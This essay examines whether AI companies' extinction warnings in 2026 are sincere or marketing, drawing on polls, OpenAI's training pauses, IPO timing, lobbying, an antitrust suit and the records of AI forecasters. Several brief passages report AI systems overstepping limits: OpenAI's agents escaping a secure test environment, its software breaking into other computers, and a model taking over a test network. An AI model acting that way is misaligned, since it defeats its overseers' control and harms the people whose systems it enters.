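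### What the polls found

Several organisations polled Americans that month. Public First questioned 2,064 adults online for Politico from 13 to 15 September. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports that 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. Among people who voted for the left in 2024, 17% thought destruction almost certain, the same share as among those who voted for the right. More people on the left wanted a pause, at 58% compared with 44% on the right.

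In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, 38% of respondents were very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, and 35% were somewhat concerned. But when asked which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents doing so by themselves, which was the main subject of Coxon's warning.

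It is tempting to set these figures beside a Yahoo/YouGov poll from October 2025, almost a year before Coxon resigned, and conclude that fear was growing:

| Poll | What it asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yahoo/YouGov, October 2025 | How likely AI is to destroy humanity | 53% said at least somewhat likely |
| Politico/Public First, mid-September 2026 | How great the risk is that AI will destroy humanity | 63% said at least moderate |
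| Quinnipiac, released 30 September 2026 | Concern that AI could threaten human survival | 73% said very or somewhat concerned |

The three questions measure different things. Someone who believes AI has a 10% chance of destroying humanity could tell Yahoo's pollsters that it was unlikely, Politico's that the risk was significant and Quinnipiac's that they were very concerned, without changing their mind. The table is therefore compatible with fear rising, holding steady or even falling slightly. But it does show that fear of extinction was common well before September 2026, so Coxon cannot have created most of it.

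Support for halting AI development varied with the answers a poll offered. In Politico's poll, 48% wanted to pause development and 31% wanted to continue. Quinnipiac offered four options, and 30% chose to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47% chose to slow down. Support for a halt differed by 18 percentage points between these two polls from the same month, probably because many people who would choose a pause over continuing prefer a slowdown when it is offered. That gap is larger than the ten points between Yahoo's result and Politico's. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, published on 18 September, also found that Americans wanted to slow AI's development but not stop it.

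Polls that repeat a question in the same words are better evidence of change. Reuters/Ipsos has asked since March 2026 whether AI is having a negative effect on society. In its online poll of 1,277 adults from 17 to 20 September, 39% thought so, up from 36% in August and the highest figure so far, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. But the three-point rise could be chance, because each poll has a margin of error of about three points and the margin on the difference between two polls is about four. Quinnipiac asked in March and again in September whether AI would do more harm than good in people's daily lives. In September 53% expected more harm, little changed from March, even though the breach and Coxon's resignation had happened in between.

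In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% said they had followed reports of AI companies calling for a slowdown, 55% thought slowing down would be good, and 13% thought it would be bad. A warning can draw attention without changing what people think of AI in general. However, the repeated questions are not about extinction, so that fear could have changed without affecting the answers.

None of these polls is later than September 2026, so they cannot show whether concern lasted until the November elections or affected how anyone voted. Amodei (2026) was still pressing his case that month in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which proposed principles for legislation, but this does not show that the public was still concerned. To find out whether the fear has lasted, Politico or Quinnipiac would have to ask about human survival again in the same words.

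## Are the warnings a sales pitch?

Jacob Coxon wrote that his colleagues' fear of AI was "not a marketing stunt", but some commentators saw Dario Amodei's essay, published the same week, as an advertisement for Anthropic's shares. In *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026), Michael Serazio, a professor of communication at Boston College, argues that both could be right, because a warning can be "both alarmist and advertising" whether or not the speaker intends it. AI companies spend enormous sums on a business that has yet to prove itself, so investors need to believe they are paying for something of unequalled power, and a warning of extinction implies that the technology has such power.

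The suspicion that the warnings are a sales pitch predates the events of 2026. In March 2023, Sam Altman said he was "a little bit scared" of the technology he was selling, and the Los Angeles Times column *Afraid of AI?* (2023) attributed such talk to marketing strategy.

### Belief, profit and truth

People who call a warning a sales pitch may mean that the speaker doesn't believe it, that the speaker profits from it, or that it is false. These are separate questions, and answering one doesn't settle the others. Someone who sells flood insurance may earn commissions while privately expecting no flood, and a flood may still come. An inventor may get rich from a medicine that he sincerely believes in but that doesn't work.

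*The men building AI want us to fear it* (Samrat X and Sharma, 2026) sorts people by their views on AI into those who think it may kill everyone, those who think the heads of AI companies are trying to fool everyone, and those who don't know. It adds a fourth group, who think the company heads may be fooling everyone and that AI may still kill everyone.

The same announcement can be both a warning and a sales pitch. On 8 September, the day Coxon resigned, OpenAI published details of how AI was speeding up its own work. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, described growing dangers and said he hoped the industry would slow down (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). Even if Pachocki was sincere, an investor could read this as good news about the product and a regulator as a reason to restrict it.

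Sincere people can also be unsure whether they are right. Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that a 10% chance of extinction seemed "not an unreasonable estimate", but added that nobody really knows how to make a sensible one.

Motives are hard to observe, but the two explanations predict different behaviour:

| | If the warnings are mainly marketing | If the speakers mainly mean them |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | They cluster around product launches and fundraising | They follow new evidence of danger, and some come before there is any product |
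| Who speaks | Mostly people with something to sell | People with and without something to sell |
| Costs | Speakers avoid losing money | Some speakers accept losses |
| Rules sought | Vague or voluntary rules, or rules that mainly burden rivals | Rules that bind the speaker's own company |

A company whose leaders believe their warnings and also benefit from them would show signs of both sincerity and self-interest. These predictions don't depend on whether AI is dangerous.

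### Who warned, and when

I. J. Good had no AI to sell in 1965, and the Singularity Institute was warning of catastrophe when there was hardly any AI to buy. By Altman's account, Eliezer Yudkowsky helped inspire OpenAI. Marketing therefore can't explain where the idea came from, though it could explain why companies repeat it.

Campaigners outside the companies have financial backers too. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that over the past decade wealthy technology donors had spent hundreds of millions of dollars on non-profits and grants that urged elite institutions to take existential risk seriously. *The Psychology of AI Doom*, a letter to readers of the AI newsletter The Batch, complains more generally that "there are incentives for doomsaying". A researcher who lives on such grants has a reason to keep worrying. But donors who want AI to slow down aren't paying to advertise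 it, so this is a different accusation from Serazio's.

Some people have risked their own money to speak out. Daniel Kokotajlo, who now leads the AI Futures Project, left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, although he expected to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later dropped the condition, and he kept the shares. Coxon left Anthropic two months before his shares were due to vest, and said the money barely affected his decision, according to The Free Press Journal. Fame may be some compensation. These choices are still strong evidence of sincerity, but hardly show that the warnings are accurate, since people have also given up fortunes for mistaken causes.

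If fear reliably sold AI, Jensen Huang and Mark Zuckerberg would have reason to spread it. Huang instead complains that it discourages investment. He may be wrong, but he evidently doesn't think the warnings help Nvidia's sales.

Anthropic may be a special case because it competes partly on its reputation for caution. Coxon told interviewers that he moved there from OpenAI because of this reputation. Warnings can therefore help a company recruit scarce researchers, even if they frighten some investors and customers. This commercial benefit would exist even if everyone at the company were sincere.

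### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI's two pauses are a better test of its sincerity than its statements, because a company that stops work loses time and money. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the newest models it planned to release. In this stage of training, a model improves by trial and error. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold. The company was responding to the breach at Hugging Face and to early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its own safety rules. Those rules required stronger safeguards before development could resume, according to ARY News' *OpenAI slows advanced AI development after cyberattack* (2026).

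OpenAI acknowledged significant costs and delays to its research, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). Its new monitoring system added about 20% to the computing needed for the work it monitored. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI promised not to bill customers for the extra computing, and that Anthropic said at the time that it did not need to slow down. Altman said the whole field would have to agree on safety standards, but that OpenAI "will act unilaterally in the meantime", according to The Tribune's *OpenAI pauses frontier reinforcement learning*.

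Not everyone believed him. Liu (2026), writing for the Chinese business news service Yicai, reported that some people online called the pause a fashionable kind of marketing. Others wondered whether AI companies would start citing safety whenever a training run went badly, since outsiders can't easily tell a safety pause from a failed run. OpenAI did have bad news to distract from, since its operating loss had widened from $9.3 billion in the first quarter to $12.3 billion in the second, even though its revenue had grown by 18% to $6.7 billion. Anthropic took in more than $11.5 billion in the second quarter.

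OpenAI released Astra soon afterwards, and Zvi Mowshowitz found it impressive, which makes a failing research programme a less likely explanation. The large run on hold could still have had problems, because Altman had said the pause would affect later releases, not the next one.

On 26 September, Fortune reported another pause, after OpenAI's agents had again escaped a secure test environment. OpenAI later wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* that it had paused both the training and the evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October.

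The pauses count against the idea that OpenAI treats danger only as a selling point. But a company whose software has just broken into someone else's computers has ordinary reasons to stop and fix it, such as avoiding lawsuits and keeping customers. So the pauses are better evidence that OpenAI feared another break-in than that it feared human extinction.

### The share sales

OpenAI and Anthropic both planned to sell shares to the public for the first time in 2026, through an initial public offering (IPO), but postponed it. Altman encouraged the view that the companies gave up money for safety, which the delays alone do not prove. On 11 September he told *Fortune* that, given everything happening with safety, it was an "ill-advised moment to go public", and he ruled out 2026. Garfinkle (2026), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*, called the safety fears valid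 but wondered whether apocalyptic fears are easier to discuss than present concerns.

OpenAI had been leaning towards a 2027 IPO since June, for reasons other than safety. Its bankers warned that volatile technology stocks and the weak performance of SpaceX's newly listed shares could put off small investors, according to The Straits Times' *ChatGPT owner OpenAI may delay IPO until 2027 on tech stock volatility* (2026). The Decoder's *Altman won't go public for less than $1 trillion* (2026) reports that advisers told Altman he could wait for a $1 trillion valuation or go public sooner at a lower one, and that he called anything below a trillion a "nonstarter". Safety may have strengthened the decision in September, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI was already leaning that way eleven weeks earlier.

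If talk of superintelligence was meant to attract investors, it hadn't done much for OpenAI by December. In September, the company hoped to raise $30 billion privately at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. It cut this to no more than $20 billion at $1.25 trillion because investors showed less interest than it expected, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). A falling market could also explain their lower interest.

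Anthropic also had commercial reasons for its delays. By 5 September, three days before Coxon resigned, it had moved the start of its IPO marketing to mid-October while it arranged a large credit facility, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic pushes back IPO timeline, eyes mid-October launch*. It then moved the listing to November to show investors its third-quarter results. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Reportedly Pushes Multi-Trillion-Dollar Market Debut To November* cites a source who said the company had chosen November before the public argument about safety began.

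Amodei called for slower development about two months before Anthropic sold shares. The timing fits the marketing explanation, but a call to slow down fits it less well, because Anthropic was about to ask investors to pay for rapid growth. Investor meetings were expected to cover how safety measures might affect that growth. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, which must balance its shareholders' interests with the long-term benefit of humanity. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested in June that this duty could lead some investors to value the company less. SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic's safety mission under new pressure* points out that analysts could judge it "slow and too safe" if OpenAI released a more powerful chatbot first.

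In early November, potential investors doubted that Anthropic's IPO could go ahead on time and wanted a valuation below the $1.5 trillion under discussion. BNN Bloomberg's *AI backlash could threaten Anthropic IPO timing, potential investors say* (2026) attributes this partly to the sharpest fall in technology stocks for a year, and notes that voters in many states had just backed limits on data centres. Anthropic still listed on 19 November, in the largest IPO yet. Investors ordered many times more shares than were on offer, and the price rose 17% on the first day and fell 8.5% on the second, according to The Business Times' *Like SpaceX, Anthropic ran an unusual IPO process, chafing some bankers* (2026). So many things were moving the market that month that these prices can't show how the warnings affected Anthropic's valuation.

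Anthropic's prospectus, the document that describes the company to buyers of its shares, warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). It also warns that the insurance industry as a whole may be unable to cover a catastrophic AI accident. Risks fill 93 of its 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's, according to Mint's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) counts 69,800 words in the risk section, more than four times as many as in Meta's.

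American law requires companies to disclose in a prospectus what could hurt their investors. Buyers can sue over a serious omission, so lawyers tend to list everything, and the resulting warnings are poor evidence of a sales pitch. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz was struck that the company mentioned existential risk only briefly, treated controlling its models as a fairly ordinary problem, and tried to sound as much as possible like a normal company. If Anthropic thought that fear of extinction sold shares, the filing was its best opportunity to emphasize that risk.

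In their letter to shareholders, the founders wrote that "anything so powerful can be used for ill as well as good", and they presented the share sale as a step towards reducing the risks. This is close to what Serazio describes, although they were selling the responsible handling of a powerful technology more than the prospect of doom.

Mowshowitz also noted that Anthropic would not slow down on its own, and that it expected to lose to its rivals if it failed to get AI to build better AI. It would let outside evaluators in, but the rest of Amodei's plan depended on the whole industry. David Hsu of the Wharton School told CBS News that the company was asking investors "to fund a race to more autonomous AI" while admitting that safety might not keep up. Anthropic's refusal to stop alone is weak evidence either way, because a sincere company might well believe that doing so would only give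 the lead to a less careful rival, and a cynical one would give the same explanation.

### Lobbying and the antitrust suit

The companies' record on legislation is mixed. In May 2023 Altman asked the US Senate for an agency to license the most powerful models. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of models costing more than $100 million to train to adopt safety plans, and would have let the state sue them over catastrophic harm. OpenAI opposed it in a letter to its sponsor, State Senator Scott Wiener, arguing that such rules should come from the federal government. Anthropic asked for changes, got some, and told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Newsom vetoed it. In 2025 Anthropic endorsed a milder successor, SB 53, which became law and requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report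 serious incidents.

OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047 fits the marketing explanation, since the company had asked for regulation in general but resisted a particular law that would have bound it. A company that sincerely preferred national rules to fifty different sets might have done the same. Anthropic's support is better evidence of sincerity, because the rules would have applied to Anthropic. Critics who accuse it of using regulation against smaller competitors have to explain why it backed laws aimed at the largest developers. They could answer that Anthropic could easily afford to comply, especially with SB 53, which mostly required things it already did.

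In September 2026 OpenAI promised to advocate international standards for deciding when AI development should slow or stop, "even if that means slowing the advancement of model capabilities". A promise like this requires little of a company until a government drafts a treaty or a law with a date in it.

Calling for a slowdown led to a lawsuit. On 18 September, four paying AI subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI in a federal court in California, alleging that the companies illegally agreed to slow development, which would make the subscriptions less valuable. The complaint focuses on 12 September, when Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis publicly supported Amodei's essay within hours, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). The complaint also cites a July statement in which senior staff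 at several companies said that competition made it too hard for any one company to slow down alone.

The plaintiffs think AI could be dangerous. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, said it "could kill us all" if private agreements between profit-seeking companies controlled its safety. They don't object to a company slowing down by itself, or to companies asking the government for rules, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* quotes the complaint's objection to a "shortcut" that "substitutes collective restraint for individual accountability". Amodei had foreseen the problem and asked the government for a "narrow waiver" of competition law for some conversations about safety. Altman replied that companies didn't need to wait for one.

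The suit fits poorly with the idea that the warnings are only advertising, because subscribers lose out only if the companies really do slow down. But the allegation suggests another way the companies could profit, since rivals that agree to compete less can each spend less on competing. So far this is only an allegation, and three public replies to an essay don't prove that anyone made a deal.

### Two models withheld from the public

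Companies have also announced that a model was too dangerous to release. The Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson presents two such announcements as examples of using fear to sell in *AI’s doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing*, published in The Straits Times.

In February 2019 OpenAI described GPT-2, a program that continued any text it was given. OpenAI published only a small version because it worried that people would use the full one to produce fake news, spam and impersonations in bulk. It released larger versions in stages and the full model that November. Olson writes that "nothing happened beyond stirring greater intrigue" about OpenAI's work. The mass misuse OpenAI feared did not follow the release, so its warning about GPT-2 was wrong or at least premature.

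The episode is much weaker evidence of motive. OpenAI was then a non-profit with no product to sell, and it presented the staged release as an experiment in handling research responsibly. But a month after the announcement it set up a company that could take investors' money, so publicity was valuable to it. Researchers who wanted to be careful and executives who wanted attention could have agreed on the same plan.

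In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview could find serious flaws in operating systems, browsers and other software. Some were "zero-day" vulnerabilities, which the software's makers don't know about and so have had no time to fix. Anthropic set up a programme called Project Glasswing to give access only to selected companies, including Apple and Amazon, so that they could fix their systems first. Olson found the evidence unsettling, but pointed to the slick video that came with it and to Anthropic's coming share sale. She also cited research going back to the 1940s which found that speakers persuade sceptical audiences better if they admit the weaknesses in their argument. She conceded that, without access to the model, it was hard to judge whether Anthropic was exaggerating.

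The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, was given access to Mythos Preview and found that it was the first model to take over a small, weakly defended network that the institute had built for such tests. This confirms an important part of Anthropic's claim, that the model could carry out an attack and not merely describe one. The test doesn't measure how much damage criminals would have done with the model, because a real target may have better defences and people watching for intruders. Real attacks may not provide that measure either, because Project Glasswing could prevent most of the damage if it works.

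The two announcements brought similar publicity, but someone who dismissed both as marketing would have been right to doubt GPT-2's danger and wrong to doubt Mythos Preview's ability. Reporters could distinguish the two cases by asking what independent testers had been able to check before the announcement. In 2019, testers had been able to check very little.

### What would settle motive

Internal documents would be the most direct evidence. If the warnings are marketing, we would expect executives to be less frightened in private than in public, and somebody to have discussed how a warning would affect sales or fundraising. Coxon claims that many are more frightened in private. Emails and meeting notes could show which is true of a particular company. The antitrust suit might uncover some if it reaches discovery, when each side has to hand over relevant documents, although the court would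 be looking for evidence of an agreement, not of doubts about extinction.

Whether warnings bring in money is easier to study, because it doesn't require knowing anyone's motives. Economists use event studies, which compare how a share price moved after some news with how they would have expected it to move without the news. Suppose a company's shares usually move one and a half times as much as the market. If the market falls by 2% on the day of a warning, the shares should fall by about 3%. If they fall by only 1%, the difference of two percentage points may be the effect of the warning.

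The method works best when one piece of news arrives alone. SoftBank, a large investor in OpenAI, lost as much as 12% of its value on 26 June after the report that OpenAI might delay its IPO, and the cause was fairly clear. Warnings about AI seldom arrive alone. Coxon's resignation, for example, came on the same day as OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which investors might have welcomed. Researchers would need to average over many warnings, but Anthropic's own shares have traded only since November.

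An experiment could avoid that problem. Researchers could give professional investors the same description of an AI company, add a warning of extinction to a random half of the copies, and ask what each investor would pay for a share. If the warning raised the price, Serazio would be right that it works as advertising. If it lowered the price, issuing such warnings would cost companies money. Neither result would show what Amodei or Altman believes, or whether AI will kill anyone.

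## How predictions about AI have turned out so far

Outsiders can check whether an AI company head's predictions came true, even though they can't be sure what he believes. A fair check applies the same rules to enthusiasts, alarmed campaigners and sceptics. A prediction needs a date and an outcome that both sides would recognise. If it comes true late, it counts as a miss, although a one-year error is much smaller than a thirty-year one. Nobody can score a statement that something "could" happen unless the speaker adds a probability. It also helps to score predictions about what AI can do separately from predictions about how it will change society, because many people have been right about one and wrong about the other.

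### What researchers and forecasters expected

In 2016 the researcher Katja Grace asked 352 AI scientists when AI would reach 32 milestones, such as writing a good history essay or beating people at the game Angry Birds. After ChatGPT appeared, Scott Alexander graded their answers in *Through a Glass Darkly* and found that they had expected six milestones too early and six too late. Grace repeated the survey in the summer of 2022 with mostly different scientists, and this time AI reached nine milestones earlier than they expected and none later. Their median prediction for when AI would be able to win the World Series of Poker was 2027, though a program had already beaten a champion in 2019.

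Alexander suspects that many respondents chose a delay that sounded reasonable, whatever year they were asked. Small changes in wording also moved the answers by decades. In 2016, Grace asked when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, and the median answer was 2061. When she asked about every occupation instead of every task, the median was 2138. A single date from such a survey is therefore weak evidence of when anything will happen.

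Skilled forecasters did no better on AI. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament for 169 experts and "superforecasters", who have outstanding records at predicting world affairs. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers the 38 questions that now have answers. Superforecasters had given the results that AI achieved on four tests an average probability of 9.7%, and experts had given them 24.6%. One result was a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had thought 2.3% likely. The participants expected too much progress on green hydrogen and on capturing carbon dioxide from the air, so they weren't pessimistic about all technology.

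The largest error concerned mathematical research. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers. Their median date for AI to solve a major open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that the median expert gave AI a 60% chance of solving such a problem, or substantially helping to, by 2040. OpenAI published its computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026.

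Spread evenly over fifteen years, a 60% chance by 2040 is only about 6% a year, so the experts evidently thought a solution as early as 2026 unlikely, though one in that year does not strictly contradict their forecast. Benjamin Todd, founder of 80,000 Hours, an organisation that encourages people to work on AI risk, argued in early 2025 that human-level AI by 2030 was a serious possibility. Even he gave only a 7% chance of a solution by the end of 2027.

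### How the alarmed did in 2025

The research group Epoch AI has reviewed a set of forecasts by people who mostly took the danger seriously. The newsletter AI Digest recruited 421 of them, largely through its readers and its posts on X, and asked what would happen by the end of 2025. Nearly three-quarters said they had professional or academic experience of AI, though most of those had five years or less. Half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the results:

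| Forecast for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine-learning research problems, where 1 matches human experts | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: repairing real software | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: professional hacking contests | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very difficult mathematics questions | 40% | 40.7% |
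| Yearly rate of revenue at OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI combined | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem | 2% | About 0.6% |

Forecasters predicted AI capabilities well, though they clearly underestimated AI's hacking ability. On social effects, they predicted about half the revenue the AI companies reached and three times the actual level of public concern. They also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of chemical and biological risks from "medium" to "high", which it did.

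Epoch AI wrote the review with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, which has a stake in the results because it makes forecasts of its own, but anyone can check the test scores. The forecasters who expected machines to outperform people by 2030 did about as well as those who expected it later, so a year of test scores didn't show which group was right about the longer run.

### What the 2026 expert panel expects

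The Forecasting Research Institute also runs a panel that answers questions about AI every month. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers a round held from 20 April to 11 May 2026. For one question, panel members used the "Technological Richter Scale", devised by the forecaster Nate Silver, to rate the size of AI's impact. The scale puts credit cards at level 7, as a technology of the decade, electricity at level 8, as a technology of the century, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10.

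On average, experts gave a 35% chance that AI would reach level 8 by 2040, 24% for level 9 and 11% for level 10. They therefore saw roughly a one-in-three chance that AI would rank with agriculture or higher by then. Superforecasters gave almost the same figures, while the public expected less.

The institute had asked the same question nine months earlier, and 264 experts and superforecasters answered both times. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Most people's answers moved by less than one level.

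The panel expected much slower progress than the heads of AI companies did. It defined AGI as AI that beats a very good professional at nearly all the desk work in every occupation, for no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming this happens, the median forecast was 2050, with a 25% chance of it happening by 2039.

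The panel's short-range forecasts already looked too low. METR, a non-profit that tests AI, estimates the longest software tasks a model can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. The best result was 1.5 hours when the round opened, and experts expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the round had closed, METR reported a result of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview.

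That error suggests that the panel's forecast of 2050 may be too late, but it doesn't show by how much. Software tasks are only a small part of what the panel's definition of AGI requires. The round also took place before the autumn's mathematical proofs, so the experts may have changed their minds since.

### Predictions by named people

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) keeps a record of the loudest public predictions. By September it had settled five, of which only the mathematics gold medal had come true. *2025 in AI predictions* graded some of the same claims and added one by Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and probably the best-known sceptic about today's AI. Todd supplied another. The table sorts their verdicts by what each prediction was about:

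| Speaker | Prediction | About | Due | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk | AI will be smarter than any human | Capability | End of 2025 | Missed |
| Gary Marcus | No AI will do more than four tasks on an agreed list | Capability | End of 2025 | Correct |
| Gary Marcus | A forecast that AI would solve a major mathematical problem is "pure fantasy" | Capability | No date | Wrong |
| Geoffrey Hinton | AI will make radiologists obsolete | Society | 2021 | Missed |
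| Sam Altman | AI agents will join the workforce | Society | 2025 | Missed |
| Dario Amodei | AI will write 90% of code | Both | September 2025 | Missed |
| Dario Amodei | AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs | Society | By mid-2030 | Open |

The forecast that Marcus dismissed came from Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, in July 2025. The table can't be used to rank these people, because the ledger was selected for bold claims, which are more likely to fail. The *State of AI Report*, a yearly review of the field, has a better average but chooses and grades its own predictions. Its *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) lists 69 predictions since 2018, with 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. One hit was that Nvidia would fail to complete its purchase of the chip designer Arm, which was a much safer prediction than superhuman AI by the end of the year.

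In March 2025 Amodei said that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months. According to *AI Predictions Six Months Later* (2026), published by Intelligibberish, a site with no named authors, he also expected AI to write essentially all code within a year. Neither happened on time. But in October 2026 Anthropic reported in a securities filing that Claude had written more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September. The 90% prediction came true a year late if Amodei meant his own company's code, but Anthropic's figure doesn't show that AI writes 90% of everyone's. *2025 in AI predictions* also argues that the number of lines is the wrong measure, since a program can write most of the lines while people still do most of the thinking.

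Todd found from such cases that company heads were usually slightly too optimistic, and that someone who expected their six-month predictions to take six to eighteen months would have done well. The prediction about code came true at Anthropic at the very end of that range. Todd's rule of thumb works for capabilities over the past eighteen months, but it would have failed badly for Hinton's prediction about radiologists.

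Amodei's claim about jobs is still open. In May 2025 he told Axios that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to between 10 and 20% within one to five years. That period ends in 2030, and because he said "could", the claim won't be disproved even if the losses haven't happened by then. Todd writes that AI had not had large effects on employment by October 2026, which is what he and most forecasters had expected. There are some signs of trouble for beginners, though on a much smaller scale than Amodei described. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that the median expert expects the share of newcomers among recruits at 15 large technology companies to stay close to its current low, and that some panel members blame AI.

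### Did progress stall?

Some sceptics have made the opposite mistake and underestimated AI progress. Marcus published an essay called "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" in March 2022, eight months before the release of ChatGPT. In August 2025, after a disappointing new model from OpenAI, Cal Newport asked in *The New Yorker*, "What if A.I. doesn't get much better than this?" Newport didn't predict that progress would stall, but according to Todd, the best score on FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, rose from 40% at the end of 2025 to 94% in September 2026. Todd hadn't expected a score that high until 2030.

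Results on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles that people can solve, are harder to reconcile with the view that AI only repeats what it has seen. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the test in March 2026, the leading models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% in a setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% in the standard one. Even the lower score is strong evidence against the claim that progress had stopped.

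The economy has changed far less. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics found that American businesses outside farming produced 2.1% more per hour worked in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, a growth rate at the low end of the range for the previous two years. A prediction in March that AI would soon master the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles would have been right, but AI had not transformed the economy by the autumn.

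The two figures are compatible. Todd reports that AI helped with 5.7% of work tasks at the end of 2025. If it cut the time each of those tasks took by a third, total working time would fall by about 1.9%. Spread over the three years since ChatGPT appeared, that would add only about 0.6 percentage points a year to productivity growth, which ordinary ups and downs in the economy could easily hide. An AI that was twice as good would hardly show up in productivity growth either until people used it for more of their work, which fits the view that diffusion takes decades.

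Revenue is one social effect of AI that grew faster than almost anyone predicted. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion in July. Customers evidently find the products worth buying, although their spending doesn't show how much more they produce by using them.

The technology writer Ramez Naam argues more carefully that test scores exaggerate what AI can do in real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he uses figures that OpenAI and Google have published about their staff's use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the models could handle tasks of about nine minutes at Google and, after Naam's adjustments, 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates based on test scores were 41 times as long as Google's figure and 33 times as long as OpenAI's.

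Part of that gap comes from how people measure time. METR's task lengths assume a generally skilled programmer, and a specialist who knows the project might be up to ten times as fast. That could explain a factor of ten, but the gap is a factor of 33. Naam also found that the length of real tasks at OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. His argument is stronger than the claim that progress had stalled, because he accepts the test results and uses better evidence about work, though that evidence comes from only two companies over a few months.

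### What happened to *AI 2027*

The AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, the best-known alarmed prediction, in April 2025. It is a month-by-month story in which AI takes over coding and then AI research during 2027, and in one of its endings superintelligence destroys humanity. Because of the title, many readers thought its authors expected all this to happen in 2027.

They considered 2027 the most likely single year. Their median was a different date, the one by which they thought the event as likely as not to have happened. Suppose a forecaster gives a 5% chance to 2026, 20% to 2027, 15% to 2028, 10% to 2029 and smaller chances to each later year. The most likely year is 2027, but the chances don't add up to 50% until the end of 2029. Alexander, who helped to write the scenario, subtitled his Astral Codex Ten announcement, *Introducing AI 2027*, "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated".

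The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) gives the median dates at which two of the authors, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, expected AGI:

| When they made the forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025, when *AI 2027* appeared | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | End of 2030 | Start of 2035 |

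The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model*, published in December 2025, put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's old model had. Newspapers took this as a retreat. HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026), following *The Guardian*, reported that Kokotajlo had changed his mind and given humanity extra time, with superintelligence now due in 2034. The group replied that some newspapers had compared the most likely year in the old forecast with a median in the new one, which made the change look larger than it was. The newspapers were still right about the direction, since both men had moved their dates more than two years later.

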